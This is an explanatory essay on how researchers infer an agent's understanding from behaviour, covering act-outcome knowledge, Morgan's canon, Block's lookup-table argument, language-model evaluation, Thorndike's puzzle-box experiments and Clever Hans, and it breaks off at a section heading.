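# Inferring understanding from behaviour: what tests of trial-and-error learning and imitation show about an agent's internal models

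## What it means to have an idea of an act and its result

Comparative psychology is the study of how different animal species, including humans, perceive, learn and solve problems. Researchers cannot ask an animal what it knows, so they set it a task, record what it does, and infer what kind of process produced the behaviour. Much of this work is about whether an animal that has learned to do something useful also knows what its act causes. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial systems, including the language models behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text.

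Suppose someone shuts a hungry cat in a slatted box with a piece of fish outside. Pulling a loop of cord inside the box opens the door. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike built boxes like this in the 1890s. The cat pulls the loop, walks out and eats. There are at least three accounts of what the cat did.

The cat may have been clawing and biting at loose things, as confined cats do, when it happened to move the one that works the door. This would be species-typical behaviour, called instinct in older texts, which members of a species produce without having learned it for the task at hand.

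The cat may instead have a stimulus-response habit, a learned link from a situation to an act, strengthened by past reward. Earlier pulls in this box came just before food, so the sight of the loop now triggers a pull. When the cat pulls, nothing in it represents the open door or the fish that will follow.

On the third account, the cat has act-outcome knowledge. This is an internal record that a particular act brings a particular result, and the cat can combine it with how much it wants that result now.

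All three accounts predict that the cat will pull the loop and get out, so more escapes from the same box would not show which account is right. Their predictions differ only when something changes. For instance, if the cat no longer wants what lies outside, a cat acting from habit should still pull the loop, but one acting on knowledge of what pulling does should not. A control condition is a version of the test in which the favoured explanation and a rival predict different behaviour. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1990) argued more generally, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, that one-off episodes are uninterpretable and that researchers have to study whole classes of situations.

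### Belief and desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson stated the third account precisely in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) and restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They hold that an animal's act warrants an explanation in terms of mental states only if experiments show that it depends on the rational interaction of a desire for the result and an instrumental belief, which represents the act as causing that result. On this account, the cat pulls because it wants fish and believes that pulling gets fish, so it should stop pulling if it loses either the desire or the belief.

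We can test each half by changing what the act causes, or how much the result is worth, and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of research on actions and habits, defines an action as goal-directed when it is sensitive to both changes. The review cautions that showing an action is a habit is not straightforward. This seems plausible, since behaviour can fail to change for many reasons besides habit.

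Heyes and Dickinson describe a case in which behaviour fails the test for belief. A pigeon has started pecking at a small visual stimulus that regularly comes before food. The experimenter then introduces an omission schedule, in which a peck cancels the food on that trial and the bird is fed only if it holds off. Animals often go on responding under this schedule. Two critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, suggested that this might still be rational, because chicks in one such experiment reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps often enough to sustain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with one pigeon's record over 40 trials. The bird pecked and lost its food, so the stimulus stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Then food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice. Food that the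 pigeon had got by not pecking restored the pecking, which is hard to reconcile with any belief that pecking produces food. The record comes from a single bird and was offered as an illustration, but it shows what evidence against a belief would look like.

Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so their behaviour there will look sensible even when no belief lies behind it. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that only situations in which acts have unusual consequences can distinguish behaviour based on belief from behaviour that is not. This is why so many of the experiments in this field look contrived.

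A world model is broader than knowledge about one loop. It is an internal representation from which an agent, or an observer who extracts it, can predict what follows from each act in each state. A cat with a world model of its box could predict what pulling the loop does when the door is already open, or what pushing the door does when nobody has touched the loop. The term is common in AI research, where, according to Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) in *Machine understanding*, it means a representation that preserves the structure of its target, often the causal structure. A world model covers beliefs but not wants, and an observer may be able to extract one from a system that doesn't use it to choose what to do.

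### Narrow knowledge and fragile success

People who ask whether an animal "really understands" often confuse two questions. The first is whether the capacity covers many kinds of task or only a few. The second is whether the animal's success depends on features of the one situation in which the experimenter tested it.

Whether an animal knows what its act does can vary independently of how widely its behaviour works. A cat might know that pulling this loop opens this door, which is real knowledge of an act and its outcome, but know nothing else about cords, latches or doors. Another cat might have a habit of pulling anything that dangles, which would free it from many kinds of boxes without it knowing what pulling does.

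Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of the answers right on a test. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and scores only 76 per cent because the formula ignores air friction. Neither program can do anything else. LOOK-UP succeeds only when the time is already in its table, while EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and so can make predictions for times nobody has tried. Someone who thinks understanding lies in internal structure would say that EQUATION understands falling objects better despite its lower score, while someone who thinks understanding is simply performance would rank LOOK-UP higher. Chen and colleagues leave that choice open.

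Researchers use transfer tests to find out what a success depends on. They change either the task's appearance or the relation between act and result, and keep the other the same. For example, they might replace the cat's cord with a chain attached to the same latch, or keep the cord but detach it from the latch.

### Morgan's canon

Often nobody has run the test that would decide between a richer and a poorer account of a behaviour, and both fit the facts. In such cases, many psychologists have relied on a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, later called Morgan's canon. Under this rule, an observer may not interpret an action as the exercise of a higher mental faculty if it can be interpreted as the exercise of one lower on the psychological scale. *Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 2019) records that Morgan reworded the rule in 1903. The lower process now had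 to account for the behaviour "fairly", which ruled out strained low-level explanations, and the scale became one of "psychological evolution and development".

Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". His own dog shows why he might think so. It could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. For a visitor, the simplest explanation was that the dog knew how latches work, but Morgan knew that the trick had begun with an accident. His canon is still widely taken for a rule of simplicity. Thomas reviewed 32 textbooks on the history of psychology from 1991 to 2005 and found that 18 presented it that way and only three gave a generally accurate account.

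Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reconstruct Morgan's case for the canon from two assumptions rather than from simplicity. The first is that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and the second is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both hold, behaviour that the lower faculty can produce is no reason to suppose that the higher one evolved. They call this a good argument relative to Morgan's framework, but they do not defend the framework or the canon.

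Elliott Sober had earlier criticised Morgan's canon, which prefers explanations based on lower mental processes to those based on higher ones. Simplicity comes in several kinds, and they can conflict. If humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that both inherited one rich mechanism, even though this credits the chimpanzee with more mental processes. The canon is also biased, because it reduces the risk of granting thought to an animal that lacks it but raises the risk of denying thought to one that has it, which is just as much an error. Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), proposed dropping the ranking and accepting an explanation, higher or lower, only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, and otherwise suspending judgement.

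In *Simple Minds* (2012), Heyes gave a qualified defence of explanations by associative learning, the forming of links between events that occur together. She agreed that researchers should not accept such explanations by default, but argued that they should always consider them, because associative learning occurs in a great many species and plays a large part in human behaviour too. To decide between an associative account and its rival, researchers need to test a prediction on which the two differ.

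Associations can underlie more than habits, though, because a link can run between an act and its outcome as well as between a stimulus and an act. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that accounts built from such links can capture decisions based on belief and desire. An animal could therefore acquire, and even store, act-outcome knowledge by association.

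### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether any amount of sensible behaviour could settle whether an agent is intelligent. He argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people can type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. They too are finite in number, so a large team could in principle write them all down.
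3. A simple machine could store the list. A questioner types sentence A; the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The questioner types C; the machine finds a string that begins A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types, and so it meets the definition.
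5. But it is not intelligent. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

It follows that the capacity to behave sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters. Block called this view psychologism. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), rejected the inference and argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

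Nobody could build the machine Block describes. By his own calculation, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation lasts a hundred sentences, the list has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He reasonably answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. But experimenters are in a better position than his argument suggests, because they test animals and computers with limited memories and can make up new problems. No real system can have stored the answers to every problem in a large enough set, so success on new ones is evidence that the system isn't using a complete table.

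The arithmetic does not count against a partial table. Block points out that a modest stock of stored conversations, combined with some tricks, might do as well as most people. Language models raise the same worry in a subtler form. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrows the term "approximate retrieval" for the possibility that a model may answer a question absent from its training text by drawing on similar questions that were in it. The arithmetic also doesn't rule out a complete table when the task is small, since a cat with one loop and one door needs a table of only one line.

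### Mistakes in both directions

A test gives a false positive when a subject passes without having the ability being tested, and a false negative when a subject has the ability but fails. Controls that guard against one of these errors do little to prevent the other.

Mitchell recounts a possible false positive from research on infants. In 2007 a group of psychologists showed babies a puppet that struggled up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The group concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced only when it reached the top. The original team had controlled for upward motion, among other things, but not for bouncing. When the second group moved the bounce to the scenes with the hinderer, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced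 in both scenes, they split evenly. The first group replied in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

Heyes and Dickinson give an example of a false negative. Rats have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. A researcher makes them thirsty instead, expecting them to value the solution differently, but sees no change in how they work and concludes that desire plays no part in their behaviour. That conclusion would be wrong, because Dickinson and a colleague had found that the switch to thirst does change the rats' behaviour, but only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty and so learned what each is worth to them in that state.

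An agent can therefore have an ability and fail to show it. Linguists and philosophers call what a system is able to do its competence, and what it does on a particular occasion its performance. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to examine a common argument against language models. The argument is that a system with an ability should succeed wherever that ability is enough, so when a model fails at such a task, we should be less confident that it has the ability. They accept this reasoning only where no other explanation of the failure is equally good. For example, many models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", probably because a model receives text in chunks of several characters, called tokens, and has no direct access to the letters. This is more like a problem with perception than a problem with counting. Similarly,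 people make predictable errors about probability, but nobody concludes that they cannot reason about probability at all.

If every failure can be excused in this way, no failure can count against the claim that an animal or a program has an ability. Heyes and Dickinson therefore insist that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs must say what would count against the explanation. Otherwise, the same explanation could be given for a sunflower turning to the light.

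### The same rules for machines

Several groups have proposed that AI researchers adopt these practices wholesale. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against both underestimating and overestimating what a system can do. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object, but the container that the experimenters used to move it had distracted them. They compare this with language models that fail at long sums because of how tokens break up the digits. Their example of overestimation is image classifiers that match human accuracy but collapse when someone alters a picture in ways people cannot see. In *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) draw five principles from animal research and apply them to transitive inference, the step from "A is more than B" and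 "B is more than C" to "A is more than C".

Mitchell adds that evaluators should examine how a system gets its answers. Her group gave three AI models puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases the rule was wrong, or it fitted the examples without capturing the idea behind the puzzle. A stated rule is imperfect evidence, since a model may produce its grid by one process and its explanation by another, but scoring only the grids would have hidden this difference between the models and people.

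## Cats, dogs and chicks in puzzle boxes: Thorndike's experiments of 1898

Thorndike was 23 and had studied psychology for two years when he ran these experiments (Clark, 2019, *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*). Most of what people then believed about clever animals came from stories about remarkable pets. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Thorndike complained that thousands of cats sit yowling behind closed doors and nobody writes to a professor about them, but a single cat that claws at a doorknob gets into all the books. He wanted to watch ordinary animals from the beginning of their learning, under conditions anyone could repeat.

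Most of the cats' boxes measured about 20 by 15 by 12 inches. In box A, the cat had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor at the front. Box C had a wooden button to turn, box D a string to pull and box I a lever to press. Box K required three separate acts. Box Z had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike let some cats out of it whenever they licked themselves, and others whenever they scratched. He used about a dozen cats, nearly all less than a year old, and kept them extremely hungry, with fish in sight outside the box. He tested three dogs and a larger number of chicks in separate boxes and pens. The chicks were too delicate to starve, so he relied on their dislike of being alone to motivate them.

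A cat new to the boxes would squeeze, claw and bite at everything for eight or ten minutes, and eventually it would hit the loop or the button. Thorndike let it eat, put it back and timed it again. Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A the first time, then 30, then 90, and by the 24th trial it needed only 7. He believed that the pleasure of escaping "stamped in" the successful impulse, while the useless ones died away. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that this is a pure stimulus-response theory, in which pleasure strengthens the link between the situation and the act but does not become part of what the animal learns. The cat comes to feel like clawing the loop when it is in that box, without coming to expect fish.

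### Romanes's door-opening cats

Thorndike designed two of the boxes as a reply to the naturalist George Romanes, whose earlier book was also called *Animal Intelligence*. Romanes's coachman had a cat that would spring at the handle of a stable door, hang on with one forepaw, press the thumb-latch with the other and push at the doorpost with its hind legs. Nobody had taught it to. Romanes supposed that it had watched people use the latch and reasoned that a paw could do what a hand did. The push impressed him most, because the cat could not have copied it from anyone, and he concluded that such cats have "a very definite idea as to the mechanical properties of a door".

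Thorndike fitted box G with a thumb-latch. Pressing the thumb-piece lifted a bar, but the bar dropped back unless the cat also pushed the door outwards. He tried eight cats, one at a time. All eight pressed the thumb-piece at some point while struggling, and six happened to push the door at the same moment. Five of these later pushed hard enough to open it and get out. After repeated trials, three of the five attacked the latch as soon as he put them in. Romanes had also described a cat that escaped from a locked room by turning the swivel on a window, so Thorndike put six cats in box C, which had a button that turned, and all six knocked it round.

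Thorndike argued that if three cats in eight can learn to work a latch in a small box through accidental success, three in a thousand may well learn to open a door or gate the same way, and those three are the ones people write about.

This refutes Romanes's argument, which depended on the idea that such a performance could not arise by accident. It does not show how the coachman's cat learned its trick, or what any cat knows once it has learned one. A cat might find the latch by accident and afterwards remember that pressing it opens the door.

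### What a learning curve can show

Thorndike thought his records could also show that the cats had not reasoned. Cats 1 and 6 each got out of the latch box several times and then began to fail. He argued that if a cat had inferred what to do six or eight times, it should have been able to make the same inference the next time.

This suggests that neither cat understood the latch well. But Thorndike reports that they grew weary and eventually stopped trying, and an animal that has given up may still know something about the latch. The latch was also awkward, so a cat could have learned that pressing mattered and still failed because it didn't push at the right time.

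His more general argument came from the learning curves, in which he plotted the time to escape on each successive trial. If an animal understood how to get out, it should do the right thing immediately from then on, and its curve should drop almost vertically. Thorndike accepted that one success might be enough to fix a very simple act without any inference, and the curves for the lever and for a string just outside the bars came close to such a drop. But in scores of records he found no sudden drop for a complex act. He took the gradual slopes to represent "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

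Escape time measures several things together. It includes the time a cat needs to collect itself after being dropped into the box and, as Thorndike acknowledged, it depends on how skilfully the cat claws. A cat that knew from the third trial onwards that the loop opened the door could still get faster for another twenty trials by getting better at pulling. A gradual fall in escape times is therefore evidence against the cat grasping the whole solution at once and carrying it out perfectly, but it isn't evidence against act-outcome knowledge.

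Psychologists later found that averaging many animals' results creates another problem. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn rules, the statistician and psychologist William Estes warned that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If every animal learns suddenly, but each on a different trial, the average will rise smoothly. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, for example, most of the bees responded early and then kept responding, and the average rose because more and more of them had started.

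Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that this happens widely, and that learning in individual animals is often abrupt. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested their argument on rats that received a food pellet at the end of each 30-second signal. He fitted a separate curve to the responding of each of 22 rats. Many took a while to start, but their responding then rose fairly gradually. One typical rat needed 75 trials to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level.

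Neither result bears very directly on Thorndike. Most of his curves came from single cats, so averaging did not produce their slopes. The studies of bees and rats also used signals for food, not latches and loops. But they do weaken the link he drew between the shape of a curve and the process behind it. In the standard theory that Harris defends, each trial closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between the strength of an association, *V*, and its maximum, λ:

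Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*)

After *t* trials, the strength *V* is λ(1 − e^(−*kt*)), which rises smoothly. But if the animal responds only when *V* passes a threshold, an observer sees nothing for a time and then sees the behaviour appear. If the threshold is close to the maximum, the change will look sudden. Gallistel and his colleagues instead explain sudden changes by supposing that the animal starts to respond once it has enough evidence about when or how often food comes. Neither explanation requires the animal to work out how anything operates, so even a sudden drop in one of Thorndike's curves would not have been good evidence of reasoning.

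### Watching another animal escape

An animal that cannot work out a mechanism might still learn about it from another animal. Thorndike wanted to know whether animals had a general ability to learn an act from seeing it done. For example, a thirsty man who sees someone turn a tap and get a drink can turn the tap himself, even if he has never done it before.

Thorndike did not count birdsong as evidence of a general ability to imitate. Parrots and mockingbirds copy sounds, but he knew of no proof that a parrot would copy another parrot's movements, and he regarded their vocal skill as a specialisation, like feathers. He also set aside a story about sheep that had to jump a hurdle on their way to a ship. When someone took the hurdle away, the next five or six sheep still jumped at the same spot. Thorndike suggested that sheep may jump by instinct when they see another sheep jump, or that they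 may have followed the flock over so many boulders and brooks that seeing a jump ahead is enough to make them jump. In either case, a sheep could do this without being able to copy anything else. He did not claim to have proved this, and he thought such limited reactions might even be the beginnings of the general ability found in humans.

In the main chick experiment, Thorndike put an untrained chick in a pen, waited about a minute and added a trained one. The trained chick opened the door by pecking at it, pulling down a string with its neck, stepping on a platform or pecking a tack, and both chicks went out. He repeated this many times in each of thirteen series, using eight untrained chicks, one of which saw 54 escapes. He then tested the untrained chicks alone. The only success in the thirteen series came when chick 82 stepped on the platform after 8 minutes and 40 seconds, which he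 put down to accident.

Thorndike also trained one chick to jump off the left side of a box and another to jump off the right, and then put them on the box together. In ten trials, each kept to its own side.

For the cats, Thorndike divided box D with a wire screen so that a cat on one side could watch cat 2 pull the string, walk out and eat. Cat 2 did this more than 130 times beside cat 5, but cat 5 never pulled the string when he tested it alone, even in half an hour. The dogs did no better. Dog 3 certainly saw dog 1 escape from one box 66 times, and may have seen it another 93 times, but then spent 40 minutes alone in the box without getting out.

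Some of the watching cats did hit the string, so Thorndike had to decide whether they had imitated or been lucky. He relied on several signs:

- The watchers struggled just like cats that had never seen an escape, and paid no more attention to the string.
- Their times were long and irregular. If they had been imitating, they should have pulled the string fairly soon and got faster the more they watched, but only cat 3 got faster, and Thorndike had given it three trials in immediate succession.
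- After hitting the string, cat 6 took 16 seconds to notice that the door was open.
- In another box, cat 1 pulled the loop with its teeth, while cat 7, which had watched it, used a paw.

The last sign is weaker than the others because it is evidence against imitation, in which the animal copies a movement, but not against emulation, in which it learns that a result is possible and uses its own method to get it. If cat 7 had learned from cat 1 that the loop opens the door, it still might well have used its paw. The other signs are evidence against both, since a cat that had learned either the movement or what the string did should have gone to the string sooner.

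The chick experiment has a flaw that may have hidden some learning. Each time the trained chick opened the door, the untrained chick got out too, so it may have learned only that waiting for its companion worked. Thorndike noticed that chicks with company tried less hard to leave. The cats behind the screen could not get out this way, so their failures are better evidence.

But only four cats watched, all of them hungry and shut in, and all had the same demonstrator, cat 2. Their failures show that cats do not readily learn a string trick by watching under those conditions, but leave open whether cats can learn by watching under others. In 1969 the psychologist Phyllis Chesler reported that kittens learned to press a lever for food sooner after watching their mothers than after watching an unfamiliar cat. This need not have been imitation, but it suggests that the choice of demonstrator matters.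 Thorndike had also sent a questionnaire to fifteen animal trainers. Four answered his questions about imitation, and only one of them said flatly that a dog would not learn to beg by watching another dog. Thorndike dismissed the replies as opinion, though he admitted that his conclusion seemed too radical even to him.

### Moving the animal's paw

Thorndike believed that a cat could do an act in a given situation only if it had already felt its own impulse to do that act there. Morgan's writings suggested that the sight of the box reminds the cat of pulling the loop and eating fish, and so it pulls again. Thorndike disagreed because this would require the cat to think of an act and then do it, as a person can, and he thought cats lacked that power.

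He tested this by moving the animals' limbs for them. He would leave a cat in a box for two minutes, then reach in and pull the loop with its paw, and the cat would walk out and eat. He did this in ten series with cats, dogs and a chick that had failed to escape unaided. None of them learned the act, though he guided them between 30 and 141 times.

In a second set of tests, mostly with the same cats, he guided the paw in unfamiliar boxes that the cats might be able to open for themselves. In box C, he used the cat's right paw to push the lower part of the button. The cats did learn to open the door, but in their own ways. Several clawed at the top of the button, and cat 6 used its nose. They also took as long to learn as cats without guidance.

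The failures in the first set are hard to interpret, because Thorndike had chosen acts that these animals had already failed to find. The animals also got their food each time without doing anything, so they may have learned to wait for his hand. Even an animal that knows well what its own acts bring about might learn little when a person moves its paw, because the movement is not its own act. The second set is more informative. If guidance had taught the cats that turning the button opened the door, they should have gone for the button sooner, whatever method they used. But Thorndike tried only a handful of cats and compared their times only informally with those of the other cats.

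In his other test, he repeatedly made three cats enter a box through the door, let them escape and fed them. They eventually began to walk in unprompted after eating, first doing so on the 18th, 26th and 37th trials. He dropped three other cats in through a hole in the top. They escaped and ate in the same way, but still had not gone in by themselves after 50, 60 and 75 trials.

Both groups had the same chance to connect being in the box with getting fish. Thorndike concluded that the thought of being inside cannot by itself make a cat go in. Only the cats that walked in had felt the impulse to walk through the door.

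This clever comparison counts against the theory that Thorndike attributed to Morgan, but act-outcome knowledge predicts the same result. A cat that has walked in can learn that walking in leads to fish. A cat that Thorndike dropped through a hole did nothing to get inside, so it has no act of its own to connect with the fish. To go in unprompted, it would have to combine two things it had learned separately, that being in the box leads to fish and that walking through a doorway gets it inside. The experiment suggests that these three cats did not do this, though they may also have disliked being dropped into a box.

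### Clawing at the loop when the door is open

Thorndike mentions in passing that his cats would claw at the loop or button when the door was already open, and would paw at the place where a loop had been after he had removed it. He gives no numbers, but this may be the best evidence of habit in the monograph. A cat that knows what the loop does has no reason to pull it when the door is open, whereas a cat with a habit should pull it anyway. However, Cat 6 took 16 seconds to notice an open door, and a cat that hasn't noticed might pull the loop because it knows what pulling does.

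In other experiments, Thorndike saw signs of something more than habit. He would clap four times and say "I must feed those cats", wait ten seconds and then carry fish to the top of the cage. The cats already climbed when he approached. After 30 to 60 trials, some of them climbed before he moved. He thought the signal had probably brought to mind what came next, though he could not rule out a direct link between the signal and climbing. To distinguish these explanations, he proposed an experiment in which an animal would first experience signal A followed by event B, before B made it do anything. The animal would then be taught to respond to B. If A now produced the response, the animal must have connected A with B in its mind. Psychologists later used this design and called it sensory preconditioning.

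Thorndike assumed in 1898 that monkeys could imitate. He had bought one, but after two months it was still too wild to test. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), a collection of his animal studies, reprints the experiments with three South American *Cebus* monkeys that he had published in 1901. The monkeys could open many boxes, but he saw no sign that they reasoned about them. One had learned to open a door by turning a bar. When Thorndike added a second bar, it turned the first one thirteen times before it tried the other. The monkeys also failed to learn many simple acts that they had seen him or other monkeys perform. He did not rule out what he called "learning by ideas", in which a situation calls up a thought that leads to the act. Wolfgang Köhler later looked for something like it in chimpanzees.

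### Confinement and hidden mechanisms

The Canadian physiologist Wesley Mills objected in 1899 that a terrified, starving cat in a small box could not show what cats are normally capable of. He compared the method to burying a man alive in a coffin and inferring human psychology from his behaviour. Some of Thorndike's own observations support him. Cat 13 was older and calmer than most and struggled little. Thorndike thought that its lack of fury let it attend to what it was doing, and that such attention helped a cat learn faster once it had started. Panic may therefore have hidden some of the other cats' abilities. It is less likely to explain the dogs' failures, because the dogs were less hungry and struggled less.

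The British philosopher Leonard Hobhouse objected that the animals often couldn't see how the mechanisms worked. No animal or person could reason out a hidden connection. In one box, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, and in box Z there was no mechanism to see. Slow learning in these boxes is not evidence about whether cats can understand a mechanism in plain view. The objection is weaker for box C, where the cat could reach the button that held the door.

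Later researchers have used simpler and more visible arrangements, though Vitale Shreve and Udell (2015), in *What's inside your cat's head?*, note that cats have received little attention compared with dogs. Whitt, Douglas and colleagues (2009), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding*, tested whether cats could get food by pulling a string attached to it. The cats succeeded with a single string, but when there were two strings and only one had food attached, they did not reliably choose the right one. These cats were not panicking and could see the mechanism, so the result supports Thorndike's view of what cats understand about strings, even if his own experiments could not establish it.

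### The cats that rubbed a pole

The American psychologists Edwin Guthrie and George Horton built a puzzle box with a glass front and an upright pole inside. When a cat tipped the pole, the door opened and the cat could reach food. They filmed the animals in 1937 or 1938, according to Improbable Research (2016), and published their monograph, *Cats in a Puzzle Box*, in 1946. They recorded about 800 escapes. Cinema Cats' *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a description of the footage, reports that one cat usually got out within five seconds after forty earlier trials.

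Guthrie and Horton were impressed by how alike a cat's escapes were. A cat would often rub the pole with the same part of its body, in nearly the same posture, each time. Guthrie took this as support for his theory of learning, in which an animal repeats the last movement it made in a situation. On this theory, leaving the box preserves the successful movement because the cat can do nothing else there afterwards, and the food need not strengthen the habit. Guthrie still thought the cats had learned the rubbing in the box.

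In 1979 the psychologists Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard suggested that Guthrie and Horton's cats rubbed the pole as a greeting. Cats rub their heads and flanks against people, and against nearby objects when they can't reach the person. Guthrie and Horton had sat where their cats could see them. Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box but gave them no reward for touching the pole. The cats rubbed it when a person was in view, but not when nobody was there.

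So the movement that looked like a learned solution was species-typical behaviour, and the sight of a person was enough to trigger it. The food may still have made Guthrie and Horton's cats rub sooner. But Guthrie's main evidence was the similarity between one escape and the next, which can be explained without learning.

Thorndike had recommended his method partly because it freed the animal "from any influence of the observer", but he too was watching his cats. Most of them clawed and bit their way out, which is not how cats greet people. However, a cat could also open box A by rubbing against the loop in the right way, and rubbing can be a greeting.

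## Clever Hans, the horse that read its questioners

Guthrie and Horton's cats rubbed the pole because people were in view. More than thirty years earlier, a horse in Berlin had convinced many educated observers that he could do arithmetic, but he too was responding to the people near him. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes how the horse learned, what he seemed able to do and how he did it.

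Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who gave him lessons for about four years. Von Osten began by standing one wooden pin in front of Hans, telling him to raise his foot, and guiding the foot by hand until he tapped once. He then moved on to two pins, and later three. To teach addition, he set up five pins and hid three of them behind a cloth. Hans tapped twice for the pins he could see, von Osten lifted the cloth and said "and three", and Hans tapped three more times. Later von Osten left out the pins and just asked how much two and three made. He rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots, so Hans got food for stopping at the right tap, regardless of what prompted him to stop.

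By 1904 Hans was performing daily in a courtyard, free of charge. When someone asked him for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, named musical notes, fetched coloured cloths and spelled words by tapping out the position of each letter in a table. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

### What the commission of 1904 ruled out

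In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men investigated whether von Osten was intentionally helping Hans answer. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Several of them each watched a different part of von Osten's body while the circus manager watched his overall behaviour, and none of them saw a signal. Hans had also answered other people, including the well-known zoologist Schillings, when von Osten was away. The commission ruled out deliberate signals, as well as unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar", and asked for a serious investigation.

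The commission had found only that nobody was cheating, but many people took this to mean that Hans could think. An honest questioner might still be giving the answer away without knowing it, in some way nobody had yet noticed. Stumpf suspected a kind of involuntary whisper through the nose.

The commission tried five problems that von Osten could not have solved for Hans. Schillings gave the horse a number and left, and then von Osten came in and asked for a sum that used it. Hans got most of the sums wrong, but he often tapped the number Schillings had given him. Pfungst later suggested that Hans was responding to somebody else present who still had that number in mind. If so, the answer had to be kept from everyone Hans could see, not just the questioner.

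### Questioners who did not know the answer

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, got to know Hans until the horse answered him as readily as it answered von Osten. He then held up cards so that only Hans could see the numbers on them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Pfungst mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or a bad mood.

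| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Across all the tasks, Hans was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 per cent of the time when the questioner did not. Some of those few successes were probably luck, since he often tapped three whatever the question was. He also gave the right weekday for four dates out of 14, but his groom was present and knew the answers for those four.

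Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. His admirers argued instead that he could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for that person and played about. These figures alone do not rule out that explanation.

### Blinkers and distance

In the next control, the questioner knew the answer throughout, and Pfungst fitted Hans with blinkers 15 centimetres square. In some trials the questioner stood out of Hans's sight, and in others he stepped forward into view. Hans answered correctly in 6 per cent of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinkers in both conditions, so discomfort from them cannot explain the difference.

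An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how an unreliable control can mislead. Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of the 108 trials the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded. He answered correctly in 72 per cent of these doubtful trials, but in only 24 per cent of those in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones without sight. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anybody, which would have made sight seem unnecessary.

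Pfungst also varied the distance between Hans and the questioner, which was usually less than half a metre. Hans remained accurate up to three and a half metres, got only a third of the answers right between four and four and a half, and got none right beyond that. Distance doesn't make a sum harder, but it does make a small movement harder to see. It also makes a faint sound harder to hear, so this test alone could not show which sense Hans was using. Von Osten, who asked many of the questions, thought the experiment was testing Hans's hearing.

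### A jerk of the head

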